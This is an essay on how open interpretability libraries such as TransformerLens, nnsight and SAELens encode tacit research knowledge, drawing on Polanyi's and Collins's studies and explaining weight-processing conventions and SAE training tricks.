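# Open interpretability libraries as carriers of tacit research knowledge

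## What tacit research knowledge is and which tools might hold it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* likens it to working back from a compiled program to its source code. People in the field mostly study language models, and many of them rely on a handful of free software libraries and on courses that teach through those libraries. A paper in the field reports a finding and sketches the method, while the libraries contain default settings, worked examples and warnings about common problems. The libraries could therefore plausibly hold know-how that papers leave out, but how much they can hold depends on the kind of know-how. Philosophers and sociologists call it tacit knowledge, and one of their best-known case studies concerns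 a laser that nobody seemed able to build from the published articles.

### What an interpretability experiment does

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads inside the layers move information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations.

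The basic experiment is to run the model, store (or "cache") its activations, change one of them, and measure the effect on the output. *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens library, does this with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. It runs the model on a single sentence and records a loss of 3.999. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token. The notebook then runs the same sentence with part of one attention head in the first layer set to zero, which researchers call an ablation, and the loss rises to 5.453. This means the probability the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, falls to less than a quarter of what it was. The code changes the head through a hook, a named place in the model where code can read or change activations. A short function receives the current value and returns a replacement, which the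 model uses for the rest of the run.

A more informative version swaps activations between two runs. One sentence has John and Mary going to a shop and breaks off just as Mary hands over some milk, before it names the person who receives it. GPT-2 Small prefers to continue with "John", whose logit exceeds that of "Mary" by 4.276. In a second sentence John does the giving, the preference flips and the difference is −2.738. The notebook runs the second sentence but overwrites the residual stream, at one layer and one token position, with the vector it stored from the first. The result is a fraction:

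(patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

Here "clean" refers to the first sentence and "corrupted" to the second. Zero means the swap had no effect, and one means it fully restored the original answer. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the deciding information is. In this case, it stays at the second mention of a name until heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) move it to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

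Vectors like these are hard to read, partly because a model can represent more features, or properties of its input, than a vector has dimensions. One tool for reading them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. In its basic form, an SAE takes an activation vector x, computes feature strengths f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Vf + c. Training minimises the rebuilding error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the total size of f, which keeps most features at zero. A transcoder has the same structure but is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, so its features approximate the layer's computation.

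This takes little code, but it involves difficult choices, such as which activation to change, what to replace it with, and when to trust the result.

### Polanyi, Collins and the TEA laser

Tacit knowledge in a research field is what practitioners need to get a result but have not written down, or cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example, also used in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), is a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and who may even hold a false theory of how she does it. Medicine is a closer parallel to research. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi thought the list useless to students until they had learned to apply it at the bedside.

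Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words, because instruction works only through the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry it out, and in making that effort the pupil discovers something the teacher could not say. He allowed that study can make parts of a skill explicit, but someone who has learned the parts still has to find the knack of combining them.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how this works between laboratories. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO₂ laser, or TEA laser, which ran at a higher gas pressure than anyone else had managed. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was easy to judge, since the laser either worked or did not. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed members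 of seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build one, then visited the North American laboratories that the technique had come from.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged people with it. One visit was often not enough. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped involved someone moving for a longer stay. Respondents also described two failed attempts to learn from a contact who had all the particulars but had never built the device.

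Part of the explanation was that researchers held back details. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the experts also did not know which of their own habits mattered. Collins gives his plainest example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser's circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams do not show how long a wire should be. Builders who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to fire. Builders who had seen a working laser made a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

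Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. For the electrodes of one design, the source laboratory passed on a set of equations and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found the machining impossible, and Collins estimated that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

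Collins's study is strong evidence about papers as scientists usually write them, but much weaker evidence that no written record could have conveyed the knowledge. He chose a new, experimental technique partly because it would show the effect well, and the groups were competing, so they withheld some information deliberately. The early articles served mainly to establish priority. A later one gave far more detail, including scale drawings and part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build from it, after first phoning its authors to check the tolerances. A software library is also a very different sort of written record from a journal article.

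Collins came to think that the early work had lumped together different kinds of tacit knowledge, and *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* separates three. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, like a speaker's sense of what sounds right in a language, comes from living among the people who have it. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational knowledge stays tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or the expert may not realise what the learner needs to hear. A lot of what the laser builders knew was relational. Collins thinks people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, as far as anyone can now foresee. All three feel the same to the learner, and they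 usually occur together.

Interpretability involves little somatic knowledge, because running a notebook takes no particular physical skill. The rest of its tacit knowledge has a relational part, which is probably large and which someone could write down, and a collective part, which may be hard to write down.

### Four kinds of unpublished know-how

Collins categorises knowledge by what keeps it tacit. To work out what a library can hold, it helps to sort knowledge by its function instead. Omitted details, conventions, tricks and judgement are four kinds that are easy to confuse.

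Omitted detail is what authors know but leave out for space. The ablation in the TransformerLens notebook shows what can go wrong without it. In the text, Nanda proposes ablating head 7, but the code ablates head 8. A reader with only the prose would ablate the wrong head, probably get a different loss, and have little chance of working out why. The code shows which head produced the loss of 5.453 and that "ablate" meant setting the head's value vectors to zero, where another researcher might have substituted an average. Code can hold this kind of detail completely because it will not run until someone has specified every step.

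A convention is a choice among workable options that others must match for results to agree. In the name-swapping experiment, Nanda overwrote the residual stream at the *start* of each layer. The shift in the map therefore appears at layers 8 and 9, although the heads responsible for it are in layers 7 and 8, and Nanda warns readers of this in a note. Someone who overwrote the stream at the end of each layer would see the same shift one layer earlier. Both maps are right, but two groups that did not know of each other's choice could argue about where the computation happens. Even names vary. GPT-2 keeps its layers under "transformer.h" and LLaMA under "model.layers". In *nnterp*, Dumas set out to remove such mismatches with a common interface. Code holds conventions very well, but people who use the same library share its choices and may not know that there were alternatives.

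Tricks are the steps that make a method work in practice, whether or not anyone knows why. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) documents another case from physics, the attempts to measure how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Physicists express this property as a quality factor, Q. A Moscow group had reported values up to 4 × 10⁸ for about twenty years, but nobody elsewhere got above roughly 5 × 10⁷ until 1999. The crystal hung in a loop of thread, and friction at the thread could ruin the measurement. When a Moscow physicist came to work with a group in Glasgow, his hosts saw him grease the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. They adopted the ear method and found that some people's grease worked reliably and other people's did not. The Moscow group had mentioned a fatty film in their own book and suggested pork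 fat, but they did not specify how much to use.

Tricks are easier to record in software than in the sapphire experiments, because a detail like the amount of grease would be a number in a file. If a researcher finds that SAE training goes better when the program restarts features that have stopped responding to anything, the training script has to contain an exact rule for when and how to do it. A script even preserves steps whose importance its author never noticed, because anyone who reruns it repeats all of them. But it may not show which steps matter, so the next user may carefully keep a setting that could have had almost any value, as one group did with its electrodes, or remove the one that made the method work.

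That leaves judgement about what to try and what to believe. The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a value once several runs in a morning agreed, whereas their visitor would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed it. An equivalent in interpretability might be deciding what to conclude when ablating an attention head changes nothing. The head may play no part in the task, or another head may have taken over. The Redwood Research team that mapped GPT-2 Small's circuit for the John-and-Mary task found backup heads that take over when the main ones are ablated. A researcher who does not know about backup heads may dismiss the ablated head instead of running another test.

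Code can hold some of this knowledge. Once someone has stated the point about backup heads, a library can include a check for them, or a tutorial can include a warning. But a library may not be able to include the sense of when a check is beside the point or how much evidence is enough, because that depends on what other researchers in the field would accept. Collins calls this kind of knowledge collective. In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but people still have to judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. As a partial remedy, Collins proposed that papers report how hard a result was to get, including how many months and runs it took and how many runs a new sample needs now. Public code repositories keep a little of this information by accident, in their change histories and bug reports.

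### The tools and the gap they fill

Collins lists "turnkey" packaging as one way a difficult procedure becomes routine. Somebody builds equipment that does the delicate part, and later users no longer need the skill. Large AI laboratories did this for interpretability early on but rarely released the results. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that Anthropic built for its own use. Researchers used it to attach "probes" to named points in a model of any size and to read or overwrite the activations there. The tool was about 1,000 lines of code on top of the company's existing systems, and the team used it for essentially all its interpretability work. Anthropic published the description but not the software, which was closely tied to its own infrastructure. It invited other laboratories to get in touch if they wanted to build something similar, much as TEA laser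 builders had relied on personal contact to supplement published descriptions.

Nanda carried the know-how out of Anthropic. He co-wrote the Garcon paper and credits Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah with building the tool. After leaving for independent research, he found the public tools frustrating and wrote TransformerLens in 2022. The library lets researchers load open models and cache, edit or replace their activations, and Nanda says that Garcon heavily inspired its core features. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain it.

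SAELens is a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It began in 2024 under Joseph Bloom, whom the TransformerLens citation lists as an author alongside Nanda. TransformerLens 2.0 removed its own SAE component and directed users to SAELens instead.

The nnsight library comes from David Bau's group at Northeastern University. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) explains that researchers write their changes to a model as ordinary code in PyTorch, the common deep-learning toolkit. They put this code inside a marked block, and the library runs it when the block ends. The companion service, NDIF, runs models too large for most researchers' own machines.

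Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up SAE and transcoder features and see which texts activate them. Johnny Lin started it in 2023 and leads it at Decode Research, which also built the site's viewer for circuit-tracer.

That library, circuit-tracer, is the youngest of the five. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced it on 29 May 2025 as the work of two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. It produces attribution graphs, which show the direct effects of input tokens and features on one another and on the model's next-token prediction. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (*circuit-tracer*, 2025) wrote it because the existing tools for finding and checking circuits were complex and scattered over several libraries. Neuronpedia reports that Anthropic also spent significant time helping other organisations understand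 the method and implement it properly.

The shortage that Nanda complained of has since eased. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) observe that a well-crafted prompt and a few dollars are now often enough to build a new interpretability tool with current AI models, and that finding what other people have made is the harder problem. If code is that cheap to write, a library is valuable more for the choices it contains than for the typing it saves.

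ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a course rather than a library. It trains engineers for AI safety research, partly through interpretability exercises written in TransformerLens. Its founder, McDougall, has also worked on interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second run began in London in May 2023 and the seventh in January 2026. The exercises are public, but participants in 2023 worked through them in pairs, in one room, with teaching assistants on hand. When asked about remote participation, ARENA replied that studying the material virtually would not be a comparable experience.

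## Conventions built into TransformerLens and nnsight

Until April 2026, the usual command for loading a model in TransformerLens also rewrote the model's weights in four ways, all of them conventions. If a paper reported loading GPT-2 Small in TransformerLens, its experiments normally used all four rewrites, whether or not its authors knew about them. The nnsight library does not change the weights, and its conventions mostly concern how researchers name the parts of a model and record what they did to those parts.

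### Folding LayerNorm into the next matrix

The layers of a transformer do not read the residual stream as it stands. Each attention layer, each feed-forward layer (or MLP) and the unembedding, which is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, first normalises its input. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which takes a vector x through four steps:

1. Subtract the mean: x₁ = x − mean(x).
2. Divide by the root mean square: x₂ = x₁ / √mean(x₁²).
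3. Multiply each entry by a learned weight: x₃ = x₂ ⊙ w.
4. Add a learned bias: x₄ = x₃ + b_ln.

(Real code adds a tiny constant under the square root so that it never divides by zero.) A linear layer with weights W and bias b then computes x₄W + b. If diag(w) is the matrix with w along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this becomes

x₄W + b = (x₂ diag(w) + b_ln)W + b = x₂ · diag(w)W + (b + b_ln W)

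Steps 3 and 4 of LayerNorm therefore combine with the linear layer that follows into a single linear layer, with W_eff = diag(w)W and b_eff = b + b_ln W. Folding LayerNorm means storing W_eff and b_eff in place of W and b, and keeping only the first two steps of LayerNorm. The old loader did this for the query, key and value matrices of every attention layer, the input matrix of every MLP, and the unembedding.

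The model still produces the same logits and probabilities, apart from rounding. The weights change, and so does the activation between the normaliser and the matrix, which is now x₂ instead of x₄.

A small example shows why folding helps. Suppose the final residual vector is (4, 0, 2), and a researcher wants to know how strongly it pushes the model towards some token. Step 1 subtracts the mean, 2, to give (2, −2, 0). Step 2 divides by the root mean square, 1.633, to give (1.225, −1.225, 0). Now let the LayerNorm weights be (2, 1, 1), the bias zero, and the token's output direction (its column in the unembedding) (1, 1, 1). A researcher who forgets the LayerNorm weights takes the dot product of (1.225, −1.225, 0) and (1, 1, 1) and gets 0, so the vector seems to have no effect on this token. The model applies the weights first, which gives (2.449, −1.225, 0) and a contribution of 1.225. After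 folding, the token's output direction is (2, 1, 1), so the researcher's calculation also gives 1.225.

The mistake is easy to make because the method that looks up these directions will also return unfolded ones. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* now warns that the method's results are misleading without folding.

Folding does not remove step 2, the division by the root mean square. This division is not linear, and the divisor depends on the whole vector, so the parts of a residual vector do not have fully separate effects. Suppose one attention head wrote (2, 0, 0) of the (4, 0, 2) above. If the divisor stays fixed at 1.633, the head's contribution to the token's logit is 0.816. If the head's part is removed and LayerNorm is run again on the remaining (2, 0, 2), the logit falls from 1.225 to 0.707, so the head's contribution is 0.518. *Transformers Don't Need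 LayerNorm at Inference Time* notes that these two kinds of measure are equivalent in models without LayerNorm. It also compared GPT-2 Small with a version that has no LayerNorm, to see whether a fast approximation to activation swapping would become more accurate. The researchers were surprised that it did not, and concluded that other non-linear parts of the network must be the main obstacle. Fixing the divisor is therefore a further convention, which a paper needs to mention separately from folding.

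### Centring, and moving the value biases

The second rewrite follows from step 1 of LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from the residual stream before each layer reads it. The mean therefore has no effect on what the layers compute. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 2) and (9, 5, 7) both normalise to (1.225, −1.225, 0). TransformerLens removed the mean by centring everything that writes to the residual stream: the token and position embeddings, and the output weights and biases of each attention layer and MLP. Each contribution then has a mean of zero, so their sum does too.

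Centring changes the stored activations without changing the logits. The example vector becomes (2, −2, 0), and its length falls from 4.47 to 2.83. The cosine similarity of (4, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 4) falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Measurements of the size or similarity of residual vectors therefore differ with and without centring, even for the same model, and an SAE trained on centred activations learns from different inputs. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* argues that centring gives the residual stream "a meaningful zero". That seems reasonable for GPT-2, since the model cannot use the part that centring removes.

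The same algebra is also used outside interpretability. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) folds the mean subtraction into the preceding layers to save computing time. Once the incoming vectors have zero mean, subtracting the mean (step 1) changes nothing, so a model can switch to RMSNorm, a faster method that omits this step.

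While folding, the old loader also centred the matrices that *read* from the residual stream. This changes the weights but not their product with a normalised vector, because the entries of a normalised vector sum to zero. In the example, the folded direction (2, 1, 1) becomes (0.667, −0.333, −0.333), and its product with (1.225, −1.225, 0) is still 1.225.

The third rewrite centres the unembedding across the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, giving token i the probability exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(c), so the probability stays the same. TransformerLens used this to make the logits at each position average zero, by subtracting from each row of the unembedding its mean over all tokens and doing the same for the bias.

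This doesn't change the probabilities, the loss or the difference between any two logits, such as those of "John" and "Mary" in the library's tutorial. The logit of "John" on its own does change, by an amount that varies with position. The maintainers explain in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* that some components add roughly the same amount to every logit, so they look influential to a researcher who is following one token even though they have no effect on the prediction.

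The last rewrite concerns attention heads. A head computes a value vector at each position, xⱼW_V + b_V, and takes a weighted average of these using attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which sum to one:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xⱼW_V + b_V) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼW_V + b_V

The bias b_V comes through unchanged wherever the head attends. After the head's output matrix W_O it is just a constant vector, b_V W_O, and since the layer adds up the outputs of its heads, it makes no difference which head supplies that constant. The loader set b_V to zero and put all the constants into the layer's own output bias:

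b_O(new) = b_O + Σ_heads b_V W_O

The layer's output does not change, but the stored value vectors do, and so does the contribution a researcher would credit to each head. LayerNorm folding has already moved b_ln W_V into the value bias, so that term also ends up in the layer's output bias.

This rewrite can change the result of an experiment. The tutorial's ablation sets one head's value vectors to zero. On processed weights, that removes the part of the head's output that depends on the text but leaves the constant in place. On raw weights, it removes both, so the two ablated models compute different functions and their losses may differ. Replacing the values with their average avoids this problem because it keeps the constant in both cases. Readers can't tell from the phrase "we zero-ablated the head" which weights were used.

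TransformerLens offers one more rewrite, which its maintainers call experimental and have always left off by default. A head's behaviour depends only on two products, W_Q W_Kᵀ for where it attends and W_V W_O for what it copies, so doubling W_Q and halving W_K, for example, changes nothing (leaving biases aside). The option uses singular value decomposition to pick a standard pair of factors for each product, which makes W_O a pure rotation. Because many pairs of factors give the same product, individual queries and keys are somewhat arbitrary even in the raw model, so raw weights are not necessarily more natural to study than rewritten ones.

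### Models for which the rewrites would be wrong

All of this relies on details of GPT-2's architecture that many newer models don't share. LLaMA, Mistral and others use RMSNorm, which has no bias and doesn't subtract the mean. In these models the mean of a residual vector carries information, and centring the vector destroys it. For example, RMSNorm turns (4, 0, 2) into (1.549, 0, 0.775), whose dot product with the output direction (1, 1, 1) is 2.324. Centring the vector first would give (1.225, −1.225, 0), as with LayerNorm, and a dot product of 0.

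TransformerLens handles RMSNorm models correctly. *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, a test report that prints the old loader's source code line by line, shows that for these models the loader folds in the normaliser's weights but does no centring at that step. It also skips centring the writing weights and logs a warning. A few LayerNorm models get the same exemption because they use RMSNorm just before the unembedding. According to a comment in the code, this came from a "dumb bug" in the developer's old training script. Anyone who uses those models needs to know this, but a paper would probably never mention it.

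Soft-capping causes a different problem because a constant shared by all the logits no longer cancels. Gemma 2 passes its logits through the function c · tanh(ℓ / c), which keeps them between −c and c. With c = 30, logits of 30 and 20 become 22.8 and 17.5, a gap of 5.4. Subtracting 25 from both first gives 5.0 and −5.0, a gap of 9.9. Centring the unembedding would therefore change the model's predictions, so the loader leaves it uncentred.

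The other exceptions come from rounding. Folding is mathematically exact, but a computer rounds after every operation, and rounding diag(w)W once is not the same as rounding each step of the original calculation. The loader warns users working at low precision to load the model without processing. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, are especially sensitive because a tiny error can send a token to a different expert and change the output a lot. The maintainers tested one such model, Mixtral, at half precision and report in TransformerLens' *Special Cases* that the error in the logits relative to the original had a standard deviation of about 0.002. They recommend skipping the processing or using higher precision. The old loader did not fold these models' normalisers at all.

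So "loaded with default settings" described different procedures for different models. GPT-2 got all four rewrites. A LLaMA model had its normaliser weights folded and its logits shifted, but kept its residual stream unchanged. The researcher could find these differences in the log warnings or the source code, but the command was the same in every case. According to the test report, the project's automatic tests covered the RMSNorm branch, but not the branches for soft-capping, mixture-of-experts models or low precision. These untested branches are the least examined part of the convention, but they are short and look right, so I would not give this much weight.

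### The extra token at the start

TransformerLens changes the input as well as the weights. When a researcher passes it a string, it adds a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text by default, even for models that were not explicitly trained with one. TransformerLens' *Hooked Transformer Config* explains that attention heads often use the first position as a resting place and lose information about the token there. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, the weight has to go somewhere, and in a model that reads left to right, every position can attend to the first. The extra token fills that position so that the first real word is not placed there.

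The maintainers give little evidence for this default. They write that it "empirically seems to give better results" but cite no measurements. So it began as a trick and became a convention once enough people had used the library.

By default, TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-sequence token to the start of the text, which moves every other token one position later. NDIF's introductory example for nnsight runs GPT-2 on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and gets activations for ten positions. TransformerLens would produce eleven, with "Tower" at position 5 instead of 4, counting from zero. The activations also differ, because later positions can attend to the extra token. The TransformerLens maintainers warn that off-by-one errors usually come from this setting, and they advise switching it off when tokenizing a fragment of a longer prompt.

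Version 3 of the library still adds an extra token to the start of a string by default for analysis, but not when the model generates text, because an unexpected first token can make the output worse without the user noticing. As a result, someone who generates a continuation from a string in GPT-2 and then analyses the same string may be studying a slightly different input from the one that produced the text. Passing tokens instead of a string avoids this, since the library adds the extra token only to strings.

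### The change of defaults in 2026

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced on 17 April that the library would no longer process weights unless the user asked. The change came with a new way of loading models. Earlier versions contained their own implementation of a transformer, and the developers had to fit every supported architecture into it. Larson calls this beautiful in theory, because interpretability code written once would work on all of them. But each new architecture took a lot of work to add, and any divergence from the version on Hugging Face, where most researchers download open models, could introduce bugs.

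The new loader, TransformerBridge, wraps Hugging Face's own code. A small adapter for each architecture records which parts of that code are the attention layer, the MLP and so on, and attaches hooks to them. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families at launch, and 3.0 launched with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Larson does not argue separately for leaving the weights raw, but doing so fits the aim of working on the original model.

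The TransformerLens migration guide calls this "the biggest behavioral change" in the release. Old analyses that depend on the rewrites must now call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model, which applies all four. The maintainers' list of analyses that need this call includes direct logit attribution, which divides a logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream, and the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict at that point. Measurements of residual-stream size also need compatibility mode, but comparisons with Hugging Face's logits need it left off.

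Two of the reasons in that list are overstated. The maintainers write that raw weights produce wrong attributions. This is true of the shortcut in the worked example, which skips the LayerNorm weights, but passing the residual vector through the model's own final LayerNorm gives the right answer without folding. They also attribute the mismatch with Hugging Face's logits to folding. By the algebra above, folding changes the logits only through rounding, and centring the unembedding causes the shift.

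The call changes the weights in place, so undoing it requires reloading the model. It has a switch that restores the old hook names but leaves the weights unprocessed, so "we used compatibility mode" is not a full description. The documentation is inconsistent about when the old names work. According to the migration guide, they work on any model loaded the new way, but according to the compatibility mode page, they work only after the call. If the guide is right, an old script can run without an error but analyse activations that were processed differently.

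A reader of an older paper now has to know which of its numbers depended on the defaults. The table applies when the paper used the old loader's standard settings and both sides treat the beginning-of-sequence token the same way.

| Quantity in the older paper | Same on raw weights? |
|---|---|
| Loss, token probabilities, gap between two logits | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Change in that gap after swapping activations between prompts | Yes, apart from rounding |
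| Logit of a single token | No, unless the model soft-caps its logits |
| Length of a residual vector, or similarity between two | No for LayerNorm models, yes for RMSNorm models |
| Effect of setting a head's values to zero | Not if the value vectors include a bias |
| One head's direct contribution to a logit | Not in general |

The main findings of many circuit papers depend on quantities in the first two rows, so they should still hold after the change. For quantities in the other rows, a failure to reproduce a published number may only reflect a different loader. If a paper's code is available, the loading command shows whether the weights were processed. `from_pretrained` processes them by default, `from_pretrained_no_processing` does not, and `boot_transformers` does so only with the extra call. If only the paper is available, the reader has to infer the processing from the date and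 the library's name. That inference is fairly safe for papers from before April 2026, but not for newer ones, because the old loader still works in version 3.

### How nnsight records an intervention

The nnsight library wrapped original models from the start. Its designers wanted to separate the experiment from the machinery that runs the model, partly because that machinery becomes unmanageable for large models. *NNsight and NDIF* gives the example of a 530-billion-parameter model, which needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. If the experiment is a separate object, a researcher can send it to the NDIF service, which already has the model loaded.

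An intervention graph starts with the model's own computation, represented as a graph whose nodes are values, such as a layer's output, and operations, such as a matrix multiplication. The researcher's code forms a second, smaller graph of the same kind. Edges called getters carry values from the model into the researcher's operations, and edges called setters carry the results back into the model's operations.

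One of the paper's examples gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in the MLP of layer 16 to the value 10 at the last token. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, for instance from "truth" to "lie". In the graph, a getter takes the neurons' values out of the model, an operation overwrites three of them, and a setter passes the result to the next matrix multiplication. The intervention takes three lines of code in nnsight, compared with six using ordinary PyTorch hooks.

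A graph is valid only if it contains no loops. A researcher cannot read layer 6 and use the result to change layer 2 in the same run, because layer 6 depends on layer 2. Doing it takes two runs, as in the name-swapping experiment.

Researchers can save the graph as JSON, a plain-text data format, and keep it under version control. It is an unusually complete record of what someone did to a model, and specifies the layer, token position, neurons and replacement value. It does not include the reasons for choosing those neurons. It also refers to parts of the model by their names in the original code, so it is only useful while those names stay the same.

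The library has since moved away from this design. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, by April 2026 the researcher's code ran directly in a separate thread, which paused whenever it requested a value and continued once the model had computed it. NDIF describes version 0.8.4, from November 2026, as still working on real values during the model's run. Researchers now have to request values in the order the model computes them. This rule is stricter than the ban on loops, which would allow someone to read layer 5 and then layer 2. The published paper is still the right source for the idea of an intervention graph, but it no longer describes how the software runs an experiment.

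A library that wraps other code also inherits that code's conventions. In April 2026 a GPT-2 layer in nnsight returned a tuple, a short list whose first item held the activations, so researchers got them with `output[0]`. By November the layer returned the activations directly, and `output[0]` now selects the first prompt in a batch. A script that used it to set a layer's activations to zero would still run, but in a batch of several prompts it would change only the first. Hugging Face made a similar change to other models, which caused silent errors in many experiments.

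### Uniform names or exact behaviour

In November 2025, Dumas described a trade-off between the two libraries. TransformerLens, which still reimplemented models at the time, used the same names for the same parts in every model, but its numerical results differed from those of the original models. nnsight preserved the original behaviour exactly, but the names of the parts varied by architecture.

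"Numerical mismatch" covers both the effects of the four deliberate rewrites, which a user could turn off, and accidental errors in the reimplementation, which no setting removed. The version 3 test suite separates the two by running each test model raw, fully processed, and raw with the old hook names. If the raw model's results differ from Hugging Face's, the fault is in the adapter. If only the processed model's results differ, a rewrite caused the mismatch, and further tests in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing` module apply the rewrites singly and in combination to find out which.

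Dumas wrote nnterp to avoid the trade-off. It runs on top of nnsight, and `layers_output[5]` means the output of layer 5 in more than 50 model variants, including GPT-2, LLaMA and Gemma. It always returns the activations themselves, which solves the tuple problem. Each time it loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to one, that interventions change the output, and that skipping a layer does not break causal order. Dumas says these are sanity checks and could miss subtle bugs. Access to attention weights is the most fragile part because it depends on the name of a variable in Hugging Face's code.

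TransformerLens 3.0 arrived at much the same design five months later, using adapters instead of renaming rules. That supports Dumas's view that the trade-off was never fundamental. But wrapping does give up the control over the calculation that reimplementing allowed. For example, the bridge cannot start a run from a middle layer, because Hugging Face's code sets the order in which the layers run.

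Common names also have limits that no wrapper can remove, because architectures differ. In compatibility mode, the hook for an attention layer's input normally reads the residual stream just before normalisation. OLMo 2 normalises at a different point in the block, so the same hook reads the residual stream after attention. DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models compress their keys and values together, so they have no separate hooks for query, key and value inputs. A script that uses these hooks on all of these models will fail with an error on DeepSeek, but on OLMo 2 it will run and return values from a different point in the computation.

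## Training tricks recorded in SAELens

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes more tricks than loading a model, because an SAE can reach a good loss and still be useless. The maintainers of the SAELens library record many of these tricks in example settings and in a guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*. They explain why some of the tricks work, give no reason for others, and in one case write that they don't know why.

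### How SAE training fails

One common version of the classic SAE subtracts the output bias c from each activation before encoding it, and weights the penalty on feature i by the length of its direction Vᵢ (column i of V):

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖Vᵢ‖

The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalises active features. Without the length of Vᵢ in the penalty, an SAE could halve fᵢ and double Vᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

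Training can produce two opposite kinds of bad feature, dead and dense. A dead feature never fires, because the input to its ReLU is negative for every activation. Its gradient is then zero, so ordinary training cannot revive it. A dense feature fires on more than about one token in 100. Dense features are usually impossible to interpret, but they help the reconstruction a lot, so the loss looks good. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Joseph Bloom explains that a weaker sparsity penalty kills fewer features but produces more dense ones, and that avoiding both had felt like "a bit of an art form".

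### A training run and the settings around it

The guide's main example trains an SAE on the MLP output of a one-layer language model. Each activation has 1,024 numbers and the SAE has 16,384 features. The run takes 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, about 123 million in total, with λ = 5 and a learning rate of 0.00005. A methods paper would normally report these numbers, but it might leave out several other settings that the run needs to work.

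One such setting multiplies all the activations by a single constant so that their average length is √n, where n is the number of dimensions. In this example, that length is 32. *Circuits Updates* (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the same step in Anthropic's training recipe, used so that a given λ has the same effect in models of different sizes. Without rescaling, doubling every activation would make λ = 5 half as strong relative to the error, because the SAE can double its features to match, which quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty.

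Bloom used this argument to explain a pattern in a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Activations get longer in later layers, and with the same λ for every layer, the average number of active features per token rose from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth. But a commenter noticed that Bloom's code divided the squared error by the length of the centred activation, which the post had not mentioned. With that division, both terms of the loss grow at about the same rate, so the pattern may have another cause.

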